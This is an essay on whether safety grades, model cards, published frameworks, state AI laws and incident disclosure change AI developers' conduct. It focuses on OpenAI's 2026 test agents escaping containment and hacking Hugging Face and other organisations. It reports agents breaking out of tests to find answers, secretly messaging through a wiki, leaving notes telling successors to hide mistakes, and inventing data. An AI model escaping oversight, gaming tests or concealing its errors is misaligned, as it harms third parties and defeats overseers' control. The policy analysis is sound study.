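The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety as well as openness. When it published its first grades in late 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But in its 2026 summary, the institute says it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher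 standards".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the institute's fourth set of grades. It covers nine companies and 37 criteria in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collect the evidence, then seven outside experts grade each company in the areas they know best. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each criterion, and the institute averages their grades.

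Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in December 2025, only Meta had improved, three had kept the same grade and four had dropped.

The criteria had hardly changed, so this comparison is sounder than the one between the 2024 and 2025 transparency scores. But the two new criteria, on serious incidents and military use, could have lowered some grades. The experts may also expect more of companies whose models have become more powerful, so a company could get a lower grade for doing exactly what it had done six months earlier.

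Over a longer period, grades have improved for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2024 Anthropic had the top grade, a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+ or lower and Meta failed. The improvement is hard to credit to the grades, because new laws were pushing companies in the same direction. The institute notes that these four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

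Bad publicity doesn't seem to have had a consistent effect either. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible marks in the December edition. All three had an overall D. By July Meta had moved up slightly and the other two had dropped to an F.

Companies have responded to the institute most clearly by answering its survey, which covers matters such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. The institute publishes their answers. Future of Life Institute (2025) shows that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) responded for the July 2025 edition, while the other four companies did not. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part that December. Five also took part in July 2026, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta,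 none of which had responded a year earlier, but xAI stopped responding.

Answering the survey also counts toward a company's grade. So does endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company might reject the ban and still be careful, so the grade partly measures agreement with a particular policy.

### Promises that companies took back

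The July 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That companies retreated from these promises while the institute was grading them suggests that the grades do not strongly influence conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes these changes as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have put anything lasting in its place.

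The companies might have dropped more promises without the grades, but the retreat suggests that the pressure is weak compared with what is at stake. Publishing a whistleblower policy or answering a survey is easy. A company that pauses while rivals continue could lose its position in the industry, and a low grade carries no legal penalty. In the inequality, G is very large, L is zero and S is apparently small. Publicity might still change conduct where a fix is cheap, as it probably was for the face-analysis programs, especially since the more accurate versions were also better products to sell.

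Outsiders could see the retreat because the pledges were public, but much else is not. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't check most of it. It admits that it often can't tell secretive companies from careless ones, so a developer with excellent but confidential security could get the same mark as one with none.

The current harms part of the institute's grade is the hardest to improve with paperwork, because it uses outside researchers' tests of the models themselves, such as tests of whether they refuse dangerous requests. But the experts combine the results with judgements about privacy, incidents and military work, so a change in the grade doesn't show that a model became safer. Following each test separately would be more informative, starting before the companies know that anyone will publish the results. Raji and Buolamwini could have settled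 the question about Amazon and Kairos with one more round of testing in 2017.

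## Do model cards and published safety frameworks change what companies do?

Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who each worked on one of the face-analysis audits, also helped introduce model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a page or two with each model, including test results for different groups of people. One sample card described a program that detects smiles in photographs. The results by age and sex showed that the program often judged older men to be smiling when they weren't, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

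Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use model cards to compare models, and that developers would look for uneven performance before release because they would have to report it. They also acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

### How fully developers fill them in

The largest study of model cards, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), examined cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Most cards described the model's training, but fewer than a fifth covered its limitations or gave test results, the sections most likely to discourage users.

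Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. Users therefore seem to notice cards, which gives developers some reason to write them. But the models did not change, and a flattering card might have attracted just as many downloads.

Cards are also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five leading models, and found 97 different headings for information about how to use a model.

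There is little evidence on whether documentation changes what developers build. The closest is probably a small experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), who gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberately included ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked on it. Eleven also received a datasheet, which does for a dataset what a model card does for a model. Those eleven mentioned the ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This supports the idea that documents can change conduct by informing people, but the engineers read a datasheet rather than writing one, and they had no release deadline.

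### What happened when cards came late

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. In 2025 all three released major models without the usual documents.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. After complaints, it published a six-page model card on 16 April, which critics found thin. A later version of the card added results from tests for dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

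OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It never published one, but in May it launched a web page of safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and it published a card on 20 August.

The next big releases, Grok 4 Fast in September and Gemini 3 Pro in November, both came with model cards on the day of release. The criticism may have helped, but new European duties for AI developers had also begun on 2 August, and Google had said all along that it would publish a card once its model left the experimental stage. None of the three companies withdrew a model while its documents were missing. Publishing a card six weeks late takes little effort, so one would expect even weak pressure to produce that change.

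### What the law now requires

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help check it.

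SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators responded to objections by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

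The law's main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and whether it uses outside testers. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework and their results, which can be part of a system card. It sends assessments of models that it uses only internally to the state's emergency services office in confidence. Smaller developers of equally large models publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

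MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, duties and enforcement in California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical. The biggest difference is that Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other American law does this, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). KPMG gives the starting dates for the California and New York laws. Illinois bills that pass in the spring normally take effect the following January.

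The European Union's AI Act covers far more companies. It applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU and adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | Who is covered | What they must publish | Start | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
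| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same; yearly outside audit also required | 1 January 2027, under the state's usual rule | Similar | Similar |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Summary of training data | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

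The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it and develop the largest models write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as in California. But they send these to the Commission, and have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to reduce the risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

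Europe relies much more on the threat of legal penalties, while the American states rely more on publicity. A developer with worldwide sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

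The industry has also become more supportive of regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers that had signed the European code as complying with the state's requirements. By mid-2026 it was endorsing the state laws as the basis for a national standard. In August 2026, after its own models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Embarrassment may explain that request, but the earlier endorsement is also consistent with a company preferring one light national rule to fifty different state ones.

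### How a company's own words can bind it

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so promises that were once voluntary become legal obligations. For example, a company might write that it won't release a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon until outsiders have tested its safeguards. If it then releases such a model without the test, it breaks the law, even though no law otherwise requires the test.

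A company can lawfully change its published safety framework, even to drop a safeguard, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

The fine is small compared with what a release can be worth. The smallest developer that the main duties cover has revenue of $500 million a year. If a new model would add a fifth to that, each week of delay costs the company 500 × 0.2 / 52 ≈ $1.9 million, almost twice the largest fine for a single violation. If the missing test would delay the release by a month, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine even if it were sure of being caught. The remaining deterrents are embarrassment and the risk that the company's own staff will report it. SB 53 protects employees who assess the most serious risks if they report a breach to the Attorney General, which helps because outsiders can't see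 whether a company keeps most of its framework's promises.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it wrote before the law existed. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level. According to Fortune (2026), the framework rules out releasing a high-risk model without safeguards.

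The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the missing ones as protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding what it could do. OpenAI replied that a model needed these only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

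Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked independence. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement.

The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, and by early December 2026 it had announced no penalty over the model, so outsiders don't know whether it accepted OpenAI's reading, had other priorities or never investigated. The complaint did make OpenAI explain its reasoning to a national magazine. But a promise does little to restrain a release if the company can decide what the promise means in the same document that announces the release.

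The case may also discourage companies from rating their models cautiously. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk out of caution, and the Midas Project based its argument on that rating. A developer that wants to avoid complaints could wait for definitive evidence before giving a model a high rating.

### Two frameworks at one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says applies parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The framework commits the company to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction.

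Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four. The Midas Project now alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year, while OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. OpenAI's system cards did report tests under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra's cyber risk, but according to the Midas Project that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

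This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on a disputed phrase. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, the law seems to require a summary of the results in the system card, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its tests under the older framework count as the assessments it promised in the newer one, but that would be hard to argue for loss of control if the older framework leaves it out.

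California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, using two older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A published assurance can therefore be risky for a company whether or not a transparency law covers it.

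In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total could be large because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for every person a misleading statement reached. At that rate, a statement that reached 400 people would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

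### The reward for vague promises

If a company can be punished only for breaking its written commitments, its lawyers will want it to commit to less. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 does little to prevent such vague promises. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the most severe risks.

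Many frameworks were already vague before any law could punish a company for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or said when it would pause development. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined each clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to see what it required and what it merely allowed, and concluded that the chief executive could still approve the release of very dangerous models.

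So the law can't be the original cause of the vagueness, but it may be making it worse. Four leading developers' retreat from their pledges to pause is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the threat of a fine played a part, because competition gave them enough reason to retreat. Researchers could test this by comparing how often companies replaced "will" with "may" in the year before SB 53 took effect and the year after, ideally including developers too small for the law to cover.

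Companies also have reasons to make their frameworks specific. Vague ones earn poor grades and may worry business customers. The yearly audits in Illinois could also expose promises too loose for an auditor to check, though that depends on the auditors, whom the developers will be paying.

### Hiring software in New York City

Rules that require companies using AI to publish information have a longer record, and it is not encouraging. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software. The city's consumer protection department has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later violation, and each day counts separately.

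The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer could post 0.75 and keep using the software. However, American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so posting 0.75 could lead to a lawsuit.

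For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it largely decides the outcome or can override a human, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt, mistaken or hiding a bad result.

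An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that New York City had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of apparent non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the right department.

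Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they don't know to complain, and nobody can count the employers that should have posted an audit. The release of a leading AI model is much harder to miss. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's system cards as they came out and see that the risk tiers were missing.

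## Does disclosing incidents change what AI developers do?

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's releases against public documents. But when a model misbehaves in a private test, outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company D in embarrassment, lost customers and legal trouble. If the company keeps quiet and the incident comes out anyway, it pays D plus a further penalty K for having hidden it. Let q be the chance that the incident comes out. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of q(D + K), so reporting is cheaper when

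q > D/(D + K)

With D = 100 and K = 150, the company should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 100/250 = 0.4. If harsher punishment for concealment raises K to 900, the threshold falls to 0.1. But if the public punishes companies for disclosing, raising D to 300 while K stays at 150, the threshold rises to 0.67 and more incidents stay secret.

Harsher shaming still gives the company a stronger reason to prevent incidents. Suppose q is 0.5. When D is 100, the company reports, and each incident costs it 100. When D is 300, it keeps quiet, and each incident costs it 0.5 × 450 = 225 on average. The company then gains more than twice as much by preventing an incident, but outsiders hear about only half of the incidents that happen.

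The inequality applies only to incidents the company knows about. A developer that barely monitors its tests will know of few incidents and can honestly report few. The inequality also leaves out the benefits of reporting. A company that reports incidents early may win trust or influence over the next law, which would lower D.

### What developers have to report

A legal duty to report raises K because hiding an incident then breaks the law, but only for incidents the law covers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of incident.

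Three of the four kinds require actual harm. In the first, someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and people die or are injured as a result. In the second, the developer loses control of a model and people die or are injured as a result. The third is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

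A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers in New York have 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, along with the risk assessments that large developers must file about models they use internally. Officials can share both with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) reports that the shared incident reports may leave out whatever the company calls a trade secret. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. This secrecy keeps D low, which should encourage reporting, but it also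 prevents most of the people who could put pressure on a company from learning about its incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to file a first report within two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. These reports go to officials rather than the public.

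### How the Hugging Face attack came out

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The tests used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarises California's lawsuit.

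Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. The two sides of the lawsuit describe the discovery differently. OpenAI (2026) said its own security team found the unusual activity. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the state is right, OpenAI had little to decide about disclosure, because Hugging Face already knew. Even on OpenAI's account, Hugging Face was already investigating, so q was high.

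The attack surprised OpenAI's leaders more than it should have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what those signs meant, and the tests resumed a few days before the attack.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt or killed, so only the law's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it's unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task. They think the test probably wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, which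 would favour reporting. The last condition, an increased risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is far from a catastrophe.

Their main complaint is that nobody can settle such questions without the details a report is supposed to provide. They want developers to report serious safety failures before anyone gets hurt. If California had required that, the 15 days could have started in late May, and a report would have been due by about mid-June, nearly a month before the attack. The state office might not have known what to do with it, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain the warning signs in writing, and the people who later restarted the tests might have learned of them.

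### What came out afterwards

The attack on Hugging Face turned out to be one of many incidents. OpenAI revealed some of them, and journalists, researchers and a government revealed others.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Agents use a German wiki to exchange messages | Before September | Researchers and journalists | Early September |
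| Six cases of misbehaviour, several during training | October 2025 onwards | OpenAI | 16 September |
| Agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | As early as May | A journalist | Mid-September |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister | September |

Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the hijacking. Reuters reporter Raphael Satter revealed the earlier probing of Hugging Face in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026).

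The Medicare case caused the most diplomatic trouble. The portal held statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI had said on 28 July that it was notifying the owners of services its models had misused. Slow detection as well as reluctance may explain the delay, since the company was still searching months of records.

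That search kept turning up more cases. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

### More disclosure, mostly on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI promised a detailed account on 24 July, the day Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from others in the industry. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave its first detailed account on 26 August.

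Legal investigation is a weaker explanation for the promise, because the formal demands came after it. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. CyberScoop reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on the Monday before the findings appeared, and OpenAI is unlikely to have written the whole report in two days. But the letter and the prospect of subpoenas may have influenced how much the company revealed.

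The clearest sign that exposure changed OpenAI's conduct came in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a disclosure procedure in response to the German wiki case and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". This fits the reporting inequality well, because the wiki case showed OpenAI that outsiders could find an incident it hadn't announced, which should have raised its estimate of q.

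Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and a safety team decides how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready to disclose within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who think managers have wrongly decided against publishing can appeal to senior leaders.

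Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, take longer and have no fixed deadline. OpenAI says security and legal obligations can delay publication. This concern is reasonable when details of an attack could help other attackers, but the deadlines are loosest for cases like Hugging Face and Medicare, where outsiders most need a prompt warning. The procedure is also voluntary, so OpenAI can ignore it without breaking any law specific to incident reporting.

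The six cases published that day fit the inequality less well. Models had left notes telling later versions of themselves to ignore instructions or conceal mistakes, and one had invented earnings data. Outsiders would probably never have found most of these cases, so by the inequality OpenAI should not have disclosed them. It may have done so because D had fallen: after Hugging Face, a story about a model hiding its mistakes could do little further damage to OpenAI's reputation. Investigators might also find the cases through subpoenas, which would raise q. Or OpenAI may have wanted other companies and regulators to adopt its approach. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios the company hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulation.

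California's lawsuit describes some limits to the case that OpenAI became open. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that, by the state's count, the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. The others may have been less serious. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI was much more willing to publish its own accounts than to let the state examine the evidence.

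### Stronger safeguards

In its August findings, OpenAI promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also deactivated the research model that did most of the damage.

Some of these changes were easy to make because the safeguards already existed. OpenAI monitored many of its other internal uses of AI, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that one of its models was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, made with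 hindsight. The company says other changes delayed its research.

OpenAI had reasons to make these changes even without publicity. The agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and few companies would leave that unrepaired. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot". There is some evidence that it could act on its own concerns without public pressure. On 20 July it revealed that it had taken another internal model offline because of misbehaviour and built new safeguards for it. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised it for doing so. The announcement is less impressive because OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models that same day, but it had taken the other model offline before then.

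But in late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, and the company didn't tighten its tests enough to stop the attack six weeks later. It made the big changes after the public found out. Publicity may not have made the difference, though, because by then the incident had grown from a few agents breaking rules inside a test to hundreds attacking another company, which is much harder to ignore.

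The warning signs had also failed to reach the right people. If the main problem was that leaders didn't know about them, investigating the attack may have helped OpenAI, as writing reports seems to have helped American water suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. Either way, OpenAI would probably have investigated a serious breach of its own systems in private, but it would have been less likely to invite two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to publish their own report on its models' behaviour.

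Customer pressure is the weakest explanation for the safeguards. OpenAI said the attack hadn't affected customer data or its products, and customers generally don't see how a company tests unreleased models. Customers could still worry that the same behaviour would appear in the products they use.

*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The company must have arranged this earlier, but it had known since the state's subpoena of 30 September that a lawsuit was possible. Legal pressure is therefore a more plausible explanation for this step than for the August changes.

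### Paused training and a shelved model

If exposure can make a developer delay a model, it has more influence than the safety grades seem to have had.

OpenAI slowed its training several times. By late August it had paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 24 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, though it found no sign that the agents had compromised the sites. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The next day OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models.

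These disclosures probably influenced the timing of the September pause, which came soon after them. But the pause ended on 1 October, after six days, according to the complaint. Exposure also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a more powerful model soon after the attack. It released GPT-6 Astra after the August report, despite rating the model's cyber risk as critical.

The strongest example of restraint is OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after company researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said the model was much better at completing tasks, but that it had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

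The simplest explanation is that the model did badly in OpenAI's own tests. The company had just spent two months learning what unauthorised behaviour could lead to, so its staff had good reason to take the results seriously even if nobody outside had heard about the Hugging Face incident. Customers may also have mattered more here than they did for the testing safeguards, because a business that gives an agent access to its files and email wants the agent to stay within its instructions.

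Legal risk also gave OpenAI a reason not to release a model that it knew exceeded its instructions. If it had released one and the model had caused harm, investigators could have used the test results as evidence of negligence. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Many of these inquiries began because the Hugging Face attack was public.

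Exposure probably gave OpenAI more reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but without internal records of the decision, nobody outside the company can say whether it would have released the model otherwise. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, leaving customers without an upgrade for only weeks.

### What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed

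After OpenAI was exposed, the first change to appear was more disclosure. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* credits the case with prompting similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta. If the exposure also deterred rivals from taking risks, that should eventually appear in how they test their models.

Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. About a week later, Meta said one of its models had got onto the internet by itself and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during a test conducted by Irregular, a security startup. A spokesperson for Irregular said the problem was in the test environment and was the same one Anthropic had disclosed.

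Anthropic therefore seems to have disclosed under less pressure than Meta. Once Anthropic had described the problem, anyone could ask which other companies had used the same test environment, so Meta's estimate of q should have risen. But both companies disclosed after the Hugging Face attack, when journalists were already looking for more cases. Both may also have first discovered their incidents by checking old tests after reading about OpenAI's, in which case they learned from the exposure before it put pressure on them.

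Google was slower to disclose. It confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Irregular had run those tests too. Google might have been planning to disclose the hacks anyway, but the timing is consistent with it believing it could keep them quiet.

The public can learn little from these admissions about whether any of the three companies now tests its models more safely. It also can't rank the companies by their number of admissions, since OpenAI's list is long partly because it looked hard for incidents after July.

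How a company describes an incident also affects how much pressure the disclosure creates. "Misconfiguration" sounds like a contractor's mistake. Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it directs attention to the model and away from the managers who decided how to test it. Such descriptions lower D, which makes a company more willing to report but gives it less reason to change.

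### Will developers keep reporting?

OpenAI's rivals have now seen the state use the company's own admissions against it. The complaint cites, among others, OpenAI's statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

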